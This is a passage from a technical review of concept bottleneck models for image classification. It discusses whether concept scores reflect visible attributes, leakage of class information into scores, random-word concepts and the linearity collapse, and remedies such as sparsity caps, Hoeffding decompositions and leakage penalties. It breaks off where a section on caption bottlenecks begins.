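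Grounding DINO's precision on the birds is 0.97 here, compared with 0.72 in Srivastava and colleagues' own evaluation. The reference labels may explain part of the gap. If they come from a majority vote within each species, and the detector receives questions only about that species' attributes, almost any box counts as correct, even one drawn around a branch. LLaVA had a similar advantage because its prompt began by naming the class of the image, so it could answer a question about a goldfinch's belly from the name alone.

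The detector also doesn't reliably remove concepts that no picture can show. Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" in VLG-CBM's filtered list for the birds, so the detector must have drawn a box for each of them at some point.

Models with poor concept scores still classified well. On the faces, where the task was to predict the person's gender, LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM reached F1 scores between 0.97 and 0.99. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A concept bottleneck model trained on human concept labels had much more accurate concept scores than these three, but its F1 score was 0.95.

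### SUB: changing one attribute

Ordinary test photographs can't show whether a concept score depends on what is visible in the picture or on the bird's species, because nearly all goldfinches in them have yellow bellies. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *SUB* by generating 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators handle such requests poorly. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator FLUX produced an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues made it generate two pictures side by side, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown, which is easy to generate. Such generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the program averaged the noise predictions for the two pictures where they were similar and left them unchanged where they differed.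 It weakened this link between the pictures as they took shape, and discarded the second picture at the end.

Bader and colleagues used only the 33 species for which a bird classifier had recognised all 20 ordinary pictures from FLUX. For each combination of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 that a question-answering model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and combinations. According to these checks, 98.9% of the attribute labels were correct. For the same attributes in the original photographs, each photograph's own label matched the species-wide vote in only 57.5% of cases.

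The next table shows how often concept bottleneck models reported the new attribute and how often they still reported the one it replaced. The third model in the table is a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by learned vectors for its presence and absence instead of a single score.

| Model | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, species-wide labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
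| Bottleneck model, labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The first model had scored 95.9% on the same attributes in ordinary test photographs. When one attribute was changed, it predicted the old attribute, which was no longer visible, more often than the new one. For one altered blue jay, it returned exactly the concept list for the species. Training on the labels of individual photographs made the model predict the old attribute less often but did not improve its detection of the new one.

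Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is harsh, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a cautious model therefore rarely predicts "present". One model with a separately trained network for each concept reported the new attribute in 0.4% of the pictures and the old one in none, so it almost always failed to detect the attribute rather than inferring it from the species. The high rate for the old attribute in the first row is better evidence that a score follows the species.

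CLIP and similar models had a slightly different task. For each picture, they chose the best-fitting attribute from a group, such as all crown colours, or "none". A large version of CLIP chose the new attribute 45.5% of the time and the old one 26.8%, compared with 9.3% for a random choice. People chose the new one 92.4% of the time. CLIP's similarity would therefore probably favour the blue belly over the yellow one for our recoloured goldfinch, but the species would still strongly affect the score. Systems that take their scores or training targets from CLIP start with this weakness.

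Generated pictures differ from photographs in ways that people may not notice. These differences could explain some of the errors, but probably not most of them, since the bird classifier was accurate on the generator's ordinary pictures of these species.

### Adding a few human labels

Labelling every training image by hand is expensive, but labelling a few hundred is affordable. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) extend a small number of human labels to a whole image collection. They assume that CLIP can place similar images close together even when it is wrong about whether a particular belly is yellow.

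Their tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from labelled points nearby. The influence of one image on another depends on the distance between their vectors z and z′:

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−|z − z′|² / 2ρ²)

The program learns the scale α and the length ρ from the labelled images. At a distance of ρ, the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. The method returns an estimate for each concept and its uncertainty, which is large for images far from any labelled one. For properties that exclude each other, such as the colours of a wall, a high score for one value lowers the others. A linear head then predicts the class.

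The experiments started with 40 images labeled by people. Each of five rounds added 60 more, for a total of 340, and the program requested labels for the concepts where its predictions were least certain. The table gives the F1 score for concepts on four collections, including one of skin lesions.

| Source of the concept scores | 3D objects | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, no human labels | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
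| VLG-CBM, no human labels | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model, 340 labelled images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model, all images labelled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The 340 images are 0.7% of the training set for the 3D objects and 7% for the birds. With vectors from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the score for the birds rose to 0.89, above that of the fully labelled model. On the faces and skin lesions, a simple linear layer on DINOv3's vectors did about as well as the Gaussian process or better with the same labels.

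The scores were also better calibrated. With good calibration, about 80% of the images that score 0.8 for a concept show it. The average calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the methods without human labels. A user can therefore take a score near 0.5 to mean real uncertainty about whether the concept is present.

However, this method may not help with the hidden belly. A goldfinch behind a branch is probably close to other goldfinches in the vector space, so it will receive their labels for "yellow belly". If the reference labels are the same for the whole species, this even counts as correct in the test. Adding more labels makes the scores agree better with the labels, but the scores describe the picture better only if the labels describe it accurately.

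### Covariate shift: learning a concept from other pictures

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful if it has the smallest possible error against the true concept labels on the task's images. They identify two ways training can fail to achieve this, even if the word's meaning stays the same.

One is covariate shift, a difference between the images that teach the concept and those on which the classifier uses it. Some systems learn concepts from a separate collection with ready-made labels. A projection that has learned "striped" from pictures of textiles may fail on the breast of a sparrow, because the backbone's features for the two kinds of stripes lie in different regions of its vector space. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known result from learning theory to limit the damage:

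J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

- J_task is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the images of the task. It is what we want to know, and we usually can't measure it because the task images have no concept labels.
- J_aux is the same error on the images that taught the concept.
- d measures how different the two image collections look to the backbone. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier to tell from the features which collection an image belongs to. If this classifier has the error rate ε, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε).
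- Ω allows for the limited number of images. It grows with the flexibility of the projection and shrinks as the number of images increases.
- λ is the sum of the errors on both collections for the single projection that does best on the two together.

If the classifier can only guess which collection an image comes from, ε is 0.5 and d is 0, so the shift adds nothing to the bound. If ε is 0.25, the shift adds 0.5. If the classifier never errs, the shift adds 1, and the bound then allows any possible error for scores between 0 and 1. The actual error may still be small, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

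Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible, arguing that the concept has the same definition in both collections. This is the weakest step, because a shared definition does not ensure that a single linear projection of frozen features can detect the concept in both textiles and sparrows.

The researchers tested the bound on Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. In one experiment, the projection learned its concepts from abstract patterns and was then tested on pictures of single objects. Its concept accuracy was 98% on the patterns and 77% on the objects. A newly trained head still classified all the objects correctly, because it could adapt to the wrong scores. To expose the concept errors, the researchers replaced this head with a fixed rule that derives the class from the true meaning of each concept. Classification accuracy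 fell to 21%. When the projection had learned from the task's own pictures, the same rule classified every object correctly.

Across pairs of image collections, the estimate of d correlated with the actual increase in error at more than 0.9. The estimate requires no concept labels for the task, so a developer can use it in advance to choose between sources of training pictures.

### Systematic label errors: sky and clouds

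Training on the task's own images avoids covariate shift, but then the labels usually come from a model and contain errors. These errors matter if they follow a pattern. For example, if the model labels every picture of the sky with "clouds" as well as "sky", each clear sky trains the projection to detect clouds that aren't there.

The derivation is short for a linear projection. Let ĉ be the predicted score, c̃ the label from the model, c* the true label and f one of the backbone's features. Training stops when no change to the weights reduces the error against the available labels, which is the case when the average of (ĉ − c̃)·f is zero for every feature. To see whether the same weights are also best for the true labels, we look at the average of (ĉ − c*)·f and split it:

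average of (ĉ − c*)·f = average of (ĉ − c̃)·f + average of (c̃ − c*)·f

The first part on the right is zero because training has finished. If the second part, the average product of label error and feature, is also zero, the projection is as good as one trained on true labels. The second part is zero if the labels have no errors, or if the errors are unrelated to every feature.

In a set of four pictures without clouds, two show a clear sky and two show rooms. A feature has the value 1 for the sky pictures and −1 for the rooms. If the labelling model wrongly adds "clouds" to both sky pictures, the average product of feature value and label is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and training ties "clouds" to the sky feature. If it instead adds "clouds" to one sky picture and one room, the average is (1 + 0 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0. The false labels then raise the "clouds" score equally for all four pictures, without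 linking the word to the sky feature. With more training pictures, scattered errors cancel more exactly, but consistent errors still create a false link.

Labelling every goldfinch image "yellow belly" introduces a consistent error, because the label is wrong whenever the belly is out of sight. These errors occur only where the features indicate a goldfinch, so they cannot cancel out, and the projection learns to recognise the species.

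Schmalwasser and colleagues trained projections on Elements using either true labels with 25% flipped at random or labels from three models. The table shows the accuracy of the concept scores against the true labels, and the class accuracy of the fixed rule. Random guessing would give a class accuracy of 2.8%.

| Training labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
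| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

With a trained head, all four classified at least 99% of the objects correctly. Random flips do some harm in theory, because a present concept can only flip to absent and an absent one to present, which pulls all scores towards the middle. But the scores keep their order, which is enough for yes-or-no decisions.

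Grounding DINO's row looks contradictory because a model can be right about most concepts and still miss the few that determine the class. The detector rarely recognised these simple shapes on white backgrounds, but most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model can reach 85% by mostly answering "absent".

To measure how systematic the errors are, Schmalwasser and colleagues compute the absolute correlation between the label errors and each backbone feature. The average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and close to zero for random flips. By this measure, Grounding DINO is the best of the three labelling models, although its scores were almost useless to the fixed rule. The differences are small, and a ranking should also consider how large the errors are. The measure also requires true labels, which are missing when people rely on a model's labels,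 so in practice someone would have to label a sample by hand.

### Evidence alignment: tying the score to a region

All the labels discussed so far indicate whether a property is present. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, by Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), adds labels for where it is in the image. People mark the region of each concept in the training images, but the trained model needs only the image.

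The model divides the picture into a grid of 16 × 16 cells and computes a value for each concept in each cell. The concept score is the average of these values:

score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂₅₆) / 256

This makes it possible to show how much each part of the picture contributed. Three additions to the training tie the score to the marked region. The first teaches the model to match the features of the belly region with "yellow belly" rather than with another concept. The second raises the cell values inside the region and lowers those outside. The third covers the belly with a blurred, noisy patch and trains the model to lower the score. It also covers other parts of the bird of similar size and trains the model to keep the score the same. Without this comparison, the score might fall simply because the picture is damaged.

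Yan and colleagues measured whether the point that contributed most to a score was near the marked part. On the bird photographs, it was for 98.4% of concepts, averaged over the list, compared with 56.2% for the best of twelve earlier methods. Class accuracy was 86.0%, slightly above the best earlier result. The test is lenient because it accepts any marked part that touches a 90 × 90 pixel window around the point. Yan and colleagues say a stricter test would give lower figures.

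Without the three additions, the same architecture scored 17.8% on this test, though it predicted the concepts almost as accurately. Concept accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of which part of the picture a score depends on. Even when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions, the model exceeded the best earlier method by 29 percentage points on the birds.

Covering a region imitates the branch in front of the belly. In a separate test on six image collections, covering the named part lowered its score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the collection, while covering other parts lowered it by at most 0.21. For a model trained without covered regions, covering the named part lowered the score by only 0.10 to 0.84. Even with this training, the score depends strongly on seeing the part only on some collections.

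The recoloured belly is a different problem, because a score can depend entirely on the belly region and still fail to distinguish blue from yellow. Evidence alignment trained the model to use the right regions, but hardly improved its recognition of what they contained. On the birds, the mean average precision for concepts, which measures how well the scores rank images with a property above those without it, was 32.1% with evidence alignment and 31.6% for the best earlier method.

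## Leakage: when the concept names do not matter

In the experiments on artificial pictures, a trained head classified almost every object correctly from concept scores that were wrong nearly half the time. It could do this because of what researchers call leakage, where the scores contain information about the class that the concept names do not describe.

Suppose a model has to tell goldfinches from yellow warblers using a single concept, "yellow belly". Both species have yellow bellies, so an accurate score would not separate them. But if the model gives every goldfinch 0.9 and every warbler 0.8, a head with a threshold of 0.85 classifies every bird correctly. The explanation for "goldfinch" would then be the yellow belly, even though warblers have one too.

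Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts carry about the class beyond the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the class, c the list of true concepts and ĉ the list of predicted scores. H is the uncertainty about the class that remains once we know the values after the bar. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If goldfinches and warblers are equally common, knowing that the belly is yellow leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. If both species received the same range of scores, the leakage would be zero.

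To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. Leakage is how much adding the scores improves the predicted probabilities. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates rose and fell with the true value in nearly all settings. Some estimates were negative, though information cannot be, so small estimates are unreliable. The method also needs true concept labels, which most systems built on CLIP don't have.

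### Wrong scores, incomplete lists and leakage

A score can be wrong without leaking or leak without being wrong, as Schmalwasser and colleagues also note. If a model gives every picture 0.1 for "yellow belly", the score is wrong for every goldfinch but contains no information about the species. The scores 0.9 and 0.8 in the example leak even though both are right. The goldfinch with the recoloured belly can show both faults at once, because a high score for "yellow belly" is wrong and reveals the species.

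A concept set is incomplete if the true concepts leave the class uncertain, as "yellow belly" does for the two species. If the scores are truthful, an incomplete set causes unavoidable mistakes but no leakage, which is a fault in the scores. However, incompleteness makes leakage possible. By the formula, leakage cannot exceed H(y | c), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the true concepts are known, and training for class accuracy rewards any score that reduces this uncertainty.

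The measured leakage depends on which labels we accept as true. For the bird photographs, the majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same attribute labels. If no two species share a combination, the labels determine the species and H(y | c) is zero. The measured leakage is then also zero, even for a model that recognises the species first and derives the belly colour from it.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, follow earlier work in dividing leakage into two kinds. Concept-task leakage is information about the class that no listed concept expresses. Interconcept leakage is information about one concept in the score of another, as when the score for "hooked beak" also depends on the colour of the belly. The formula above misses interconcept leakage, because c already contains all the true concepts.

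### Random words and random strings

If leakage is strong enough, the words on the list should hardly affect accuracy. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) by comparing attributes from GPT-3 with nonsense concepts. Each nonsense concept was one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary, such as "boy champagne" or "allied whose acrobat". CLIP scored the images on these concepts as usual, and a linear head learned to predict the class from the scores.

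The random words classified the bird photographs as well as GPT-3's attributes did with 512 concepts. They were still close with 256, but their accuracy fell sharply with 64. Yan and colleagues report that large sets of attributes behaved almost like random words across eight image collections.

Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combine random colours with the word "wings". These phrases did worse than random words when there were many concepts, even though they describe birds, but better when there were few. Yan and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. CLIP's vectors have 512 entries, and the vectors of random words point in nearly unrelated directions, so 512 similarities to such words preserve almost everything in the image vector. The vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so their scores largely repeat each other.

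Tapli and colleagues also used 2,500 randomly generated strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", as concepts, and reused their terms from Roman law. As in Label-free CBM, they trained a linear layer to reproduce a vision-language model's scores and a linear head to predict the class. On ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the strings and the legal terms each gave over 85% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for relevant concepts from GPT-3 and 91.3% for a linear head directly on the backbone's features.

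These models still explain their predictions with the usual ranked list of contributions. A reader notices the problem only because "hboxpfschan" is obviously meaningless, and would not suspect a list of plausible bird attributes with the same fault.

### Why the names drop out of the calculation

The results follow from a short argument about models with a frozen backbone. Constants are left out for simplicity.

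1. The concept scores are weighted sums of the backbone's features. If the matrix A holds the weights, then c = Az.
2. The class scores are weighted sums of the concept scores, s = Bc.
3. It follows that s = BAz. The product BA is a single matrix, so the two linear layers collapse into one, and the whole model is a linear classifier on the features.
4. If A has at least as many independent rows as there are features, then for every possible head V on the features there is a matrix B with BA = V.
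5. Training chooses B for class accuracy, and nothing in it rewards weights that make sense given the concept names.

With enough concepts, the head can therefore match the best linear head on the raw features, whatever the concepts are called.

A small example shows how. An image has the two features (3, 1), and the original head has the weights (1, −2), so the class score is 3 − 2 = 1. Now we insert two concepts with the meaningless names "gsankm" and "mancipatio", using the matrix

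A = [[1, 2], [1, −1]]

The score for "gsankm" is 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5, and the score for "mancipatio" is 1 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 2. A new head that weights these scores by −1/3 and 4/3 gives −5/3 + 8/3 = 1, the same class score as before.

The new head gives the same score as the original for every image, not only the first. Its weights a and b must satisfy a + b = 1 for the first feature and 2a − b = −2 for the second, so a = −1/3 and b = 4/3. For an image with the features (0, 2), the original head gives −4. The concept scores are 4 and −2, so the new head also gives −4/3 − 8/3 = −4. Yet the explanation for the first image would be that "mancipatio", a Roman ceremony for transferring property, adds 2.67 points to the class score and "gsankm" subtracts 1.67.

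The trick fails if the concepts repeat each other. With the matrix [[1, 2], [2, 4]], the second score is always twice the first, so every head computes a multiple of z₁ + 2z₂ and none can reproduce the weights (1, −2). Phrases about coloured wings have a milder form of this problem.

The collapse, which Tapli and colleagues call the "linearity problem", does not by itself prove their conclusion that such models ignore their concepts. A model with 32 concepts also collapses into a single matrix, but that matrix can pass on at most 32 independent combinations of features, so it matters which 32 the concepts pick out. The names become irrelevant only when there are enough independent concepts. The 2,500 random strings met this condition, since the ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 features.

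### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava and colleagues proved how the error shrinks as concepts are added. They consider a concept layer that has learned nothing, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, and ask how closely the best linear head on top of it can imitate a given linear classifier on the features. For k concepts and d features, the expected squared error E(k) of the class score satisfies

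E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)|w|² if k is smaller than d, and E(k) = 0 otherwise

where w is the list of weights of the classifier to be imitated, and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, 384 reduce it to a quarter, and 512 bring it to zero.

The theorem is about the size of the error in a class score, but a prediction is right as long as the correct class has the highest score. Accuracy can therefore recover before the error disappears. This fits the finding that 256 random phrases did nearly as well as 512.

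Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even fewer concepts may be enough. Their proof rests on three assumptions:

- The feature vectors vary in only m independent directions, so that z = Uv for a fixed matrix U and a list v of m numbers.
- The original head is linear, apart from the final softmax.
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pz), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1.

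Inverting σ gives PUv. The matrix PU has m linearly independent columns with probability 1, so PUv determines v uniquely. Multiplying v by U returns the original features, and the original head computes the original predictions from them. If 2,048 features vary in only 100 directions, 100 random concepts are enough to recover them exactly for every image.

Real features probably do not lie exactly in such a flat space. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a known theorem in which the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of features. The head must then be non-linear, such as a small neural network. It must also be non-linear if σ is tanh, because a linear head cannot undo tanh. The proof also shows only that there is a head that ignores the names, and training might find a different one.

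Trained models give similar results. Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random concept layers of increasing size and trained a head on each. On CIFAR-100, as the layers grew, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck and the error in reconstructing the features fell. Models with real concepts from several sources did only slightly better than models with random layers of the same size.

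### Rounding the scores to yes or no

The goldfinch and the warbler get different scores, 0.9 and 0.8, but a model that rounds both to 1 before predicting the class removes the difference. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with two variants that predict the class from yes-or-no concepts. In one test, the class was the shape of an object, and the concepts described other properties of the scene, which reveal little about the shape. The ordinary model still recognised 99.9% of the shapes, which it could hardly have done without leakage, while both variants recognised 24.2%. On the bird photographs, where the concepts are informative, the ordinary model reached 77.6% and the variants 75.5% and 73.5%.

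Rounding concept scores to yes or no reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues that Makonnen and colleagues cite. Many yes-or-no answers together can still reveal the class. If each answer records which side of some arbitrary boundary an image lies on, a few hundred of them locate the image quite precisely, whatever the concepts are called. A caption bottleneck also replaces graded scores with words, which are discrete symbols.

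Almudévar and colleagues found no clear advantage for the rounded variants on their own measure of leakage, but they applied it to the model's internal values before rounding, so this result is not evidence against rounding.

Rounding also discards legitimate information. A score of 0.5 for a half-hidden belly becomes a definite yes or no, so the user can no longer see that the prediction was uncertain.

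### Capping the number of effective concepts

Random concepts succeed only when there are many of them, so Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each class may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the number of nonzero weights in the head divided by the number of classes. The goldfinch and crow model from the first section has six nonzero weights and two classes, so its NEC is 3. To reach a target such as 5, they train the head with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then remove the smallest of the rest.

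The cap makes short explanations more faithful to the model. Many systems use hundreds of concepts but display only the top five. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class in bird classifiers. This changed 49% of predictions for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, both without a cap, and 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

They included a random concept layer in their comparison to test whether the cap also stops leakage. The table shows class accuracy at an NEC of 5.

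| Images | Backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP as the backbone, the random layer falls far behind, as intended. The last row is a serious counterexample, because with five random concepts per class the model recognises 68.9% of the birds, 15 percentage points more than Label-free CBM with named concepts. This is probably because this ResNet-18 had already learned to distinguish the same 200 species. Its features separate the species so well that a few random mixtures of them are enough.

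The cap also applies to each class separately, so each class can use the five concepts that happen to suit it best. Two hundred classes with five concepts each can use up to a thousand different concepts, which means all 512 random concepts in the bird experiment could remain in use.

The alternative is to shorten the whole list, which reduces accuracy more. Yan and colleagues' own 2023 system does this, and its head connects every class to every concept. It recognised 60.3% of the birds with 32 carefully chosen attributes. When Srivastava and colleagues tested it with a different CLIP backbone and only five attributes in total, its accuracy was 3.6%, well below that of the random layer.

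De Santis and colleagues object that the cap is unfair to tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts overall. That may be too few for a varied class such as pineapples, which can be peeled or growing in a field. Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which they used to compare models with equally short explanations. For each prediction, NCC counts how many of the largest products of score and weight are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the products have sizes 4, 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the first four add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 4. Under NCC, a class can have many concepts as long as only a few contribute to each prediction.

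This version does not eliminate leakage either. On the bird photographs, De Santis and colleagues' own model was more accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but similarly accurate with either from about 10 upwards. Even at low NCC, models with random words did much better than guessing.

### Labels that already contain the class

Limiting the number of concepts does not prevent leakage if a single concept reveals the class. De Santis and colleagues found this problem in VLG-CBM, whose detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. They replaced the bird attributes with random words and kept the rest of the procedure. At an NCC of about 1.5, meaning one or two concepts per prediction, the model was already nearly as accurate as the original classifier, which has no bottleneck.

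The detector draws a box for a random word on some of the pictures it searches. If it searches for that word only in pictures of goldfinches, every positive label belongs to a goldfinch. A concept layer that learns to predict this label learns to recognise goldfinches, so the word is little more than a second name for the class.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts, and again depended on how many concepts the model could use. They estimate that this correction for ImageNet would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

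On the bird photographs at least, VLG-CBM's procedure does about as well with random words as with its own concepts. The figure of 75.8% in the table above is therefore no evidence that the concepts carry meaning, although Srivastava and colleagues present the model's high accuracy at an NEC of 5 as a sign that they do.

### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues address the collapse directly. They split the concept layer into two linear steps and put a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula becomes

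s = B · A₂ · ReLU(A₁z)

and it is no longer possible to merge everything into one matrix. On ImageNet100, irrelevant concepts now cost the model roughly 25 percentage points, whereas they had made almost no difference to the linear version. Results with irrelevant concepts also varied more from one training run to the next.

So the names do affect accuracy in this design, but the ReLU does not make reconstruction impossible. B and A₂ are still adjacent linear layers, so they collapse into one, and the model is a linear classifier on the hidden values ReLU(A₁z). With enough concepts, the head can undo A₂ just as it undid A in the example with "gsankm".

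A ReLU doesn't necessarily destroy information either. Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof does not cover the ReLU because a single one cannot be undone, but a pair of units can preserve a feature. If the feature is −2, the first unit outputs 0, and a second unit that receives the opposite sign outputs 2. Subtracting the second output from the first recovers −2. A hidden layer with enough such pairs preserves every feature.

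The drop of 25 points therefore probably comes from training. The hidden layer is trained to predict how similar each image is to the given concepts. If the concepts are random strings, this training does less to preserve the information that distinguishes the classes. The layer still retains much of that information, since accuracy after the drop is around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

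With relevant concepts, the ReLU also lowers accuracy to 82.3%, from 88.0% for the linear version. Tapli and colleagues recover about three points by distillation, training the head to also imitate the class scores of a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's features. This further encourages the head to use any information in the concept scores, whether or not the concept names describe it. They acknowledge that the distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

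### Curves in place of weights

Bénard and colleagues attribute part of the leakage to the linear head, in which a given increase in a concept score always changes the class score by the same amount. They found that the real relation is often closer to a step: the class score hardly changes until the concept score reaches a certain level, then rises quickly and flattens out. A linear head fits this badly and compensates by giving weight to other, correlated concepts. For the class "frog" in CIFAR-10, the linear head gave positive weights to "horse's foot" and "feline", among others.

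Their Hoeffding concept bottleneck models use a curve for each concept:

s = b + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₖ(cₖ)

A user can plot each curve to see what a given score contributes. To get the curves, the program trains an ensemble of small decision trees on the concept scores and splits its output with the Hoeffding decomposition. This method writes a function of many variables as a sum of functions of one variable, two variables, and so on. The decomposition is unique because no part may repeat an effect that a simpler part already covers.

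Bénard and colleagues prove that redundant concepts have no effect in the decomposition. They call a concept relevant if it belongs to the smallest group of scores that predicts the class as well as the whole list, and they show that every curve outside this group is zero. To test this, they added artificial concepts that mixed existing scores with noise. At an NEC of 5, these mixtures made up between 42% and 78% of the concepts that the linear head selected, depending on the image collection, compared with between 0% and 24% for the Hoeffding models. The Hoeffding model was also more accurate on ImageNet, at 60.5% compared with 41.2%, but slightly less accurate on the birds, at 40.4% compared with 44.1%.

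The theorem requires that every combination of concept scores can occur. A long list of CLIP similarities cannot satisfy this. If an image vector has 512 entries and the list has 1,000 concepts, the first 512 independent scores determine all the others. The guarantee therefore does not apply, although the experiments suggest that the method still helps.

In this theorem, "relevant" means useful for predicting the class. If the score for "mancipatio" contains information about the class that no other score contains, the decomposition keeps it. The method removes interconcept leakage, but Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that concept-task leakage can remain. Random words succeed through concept-task leakage, so the method does little against them.

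### Training each score to carry nothing else

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective. An ordinary concept bottleneck model is trained to make each concept predictable from its score, but nothing prevents the score from containing other information. A single score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective, so in their view the model has no real bottleneck.

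One way to reduce leakage is to penalise everything in a score that its concept does not explain. For yes-or-no concepts, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises the squared distance from this target. A factor γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all yellow-bellied birds towards the same "yellow belly" score, so the difference between the scores of a goldfinch and a warbler shrinks. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs the small differences that remain.

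To measure the effect, they withheld some known properties from the concept list and tested how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts remove. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with theirs at the highest γ.

| Images | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, with penalty | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, with penalty |
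|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removes the measured leakage completely, and classification accuracy falls to almost the same level as with rounded concepts. The two ways of blocking leakage therefore give similar estimates of the accuracy a classifier can reach from these concepts alone. The accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed. On the birds, it was 96.3% without the penalty and 95.8% with it.

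The penalty also made interventions more reliable. Correcting concepts by hand generally reduced the error, whereas in ordinary models correcting many concepts sometimes increased it, because overwriting a score also deletes the hidden information that the head relies on.

The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty left nearly all of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing leakage completely remains difficult for varied images and may depend on the backbone. Choosing γ is also hard in practice, because the measure in the table requires labels for properties missing from the concept list. They suggest substitute measures that need only the listed concepts, such as how closely the pattern of scores matches the pattern of labels.

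Like the definition of leakage, the method assumes that the concept labels are correct. If every image of a species has the same labels, the method still trains the model to infer the colour of a belly that isn't visible from the species.

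## Captions as the bottleneck: text classifiers trained on machine-written descriptions

In a caption bottleneck, a captioning model describes the image, and a text classifier predicts the class from the description alone. The prediction is still f(g(x)), as in a concept bottleneck model, but g(x) is text rather than numbers. Nobody has to choose a concept set in advance, and a user can read everything that the text classifier receives.

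Other systems write a caption but give the classifier the image features as well. The classifier can then use all, some or none of the caption, and the user can't tell which. These systems are not caption bottlenecks, although papers often discuss them under similar names.

### From few-shot learning to classifying from text

The idea comes from few-shot learning, where a model has to learn a new class from a handful of examples. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, gave a model four pictures with something in common, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle. The model had to decide whether a fifth picture belonged with them. It generated candidate descriptions from the four pictures, kept the one that fitted them best, and compared the fifth picture with it:

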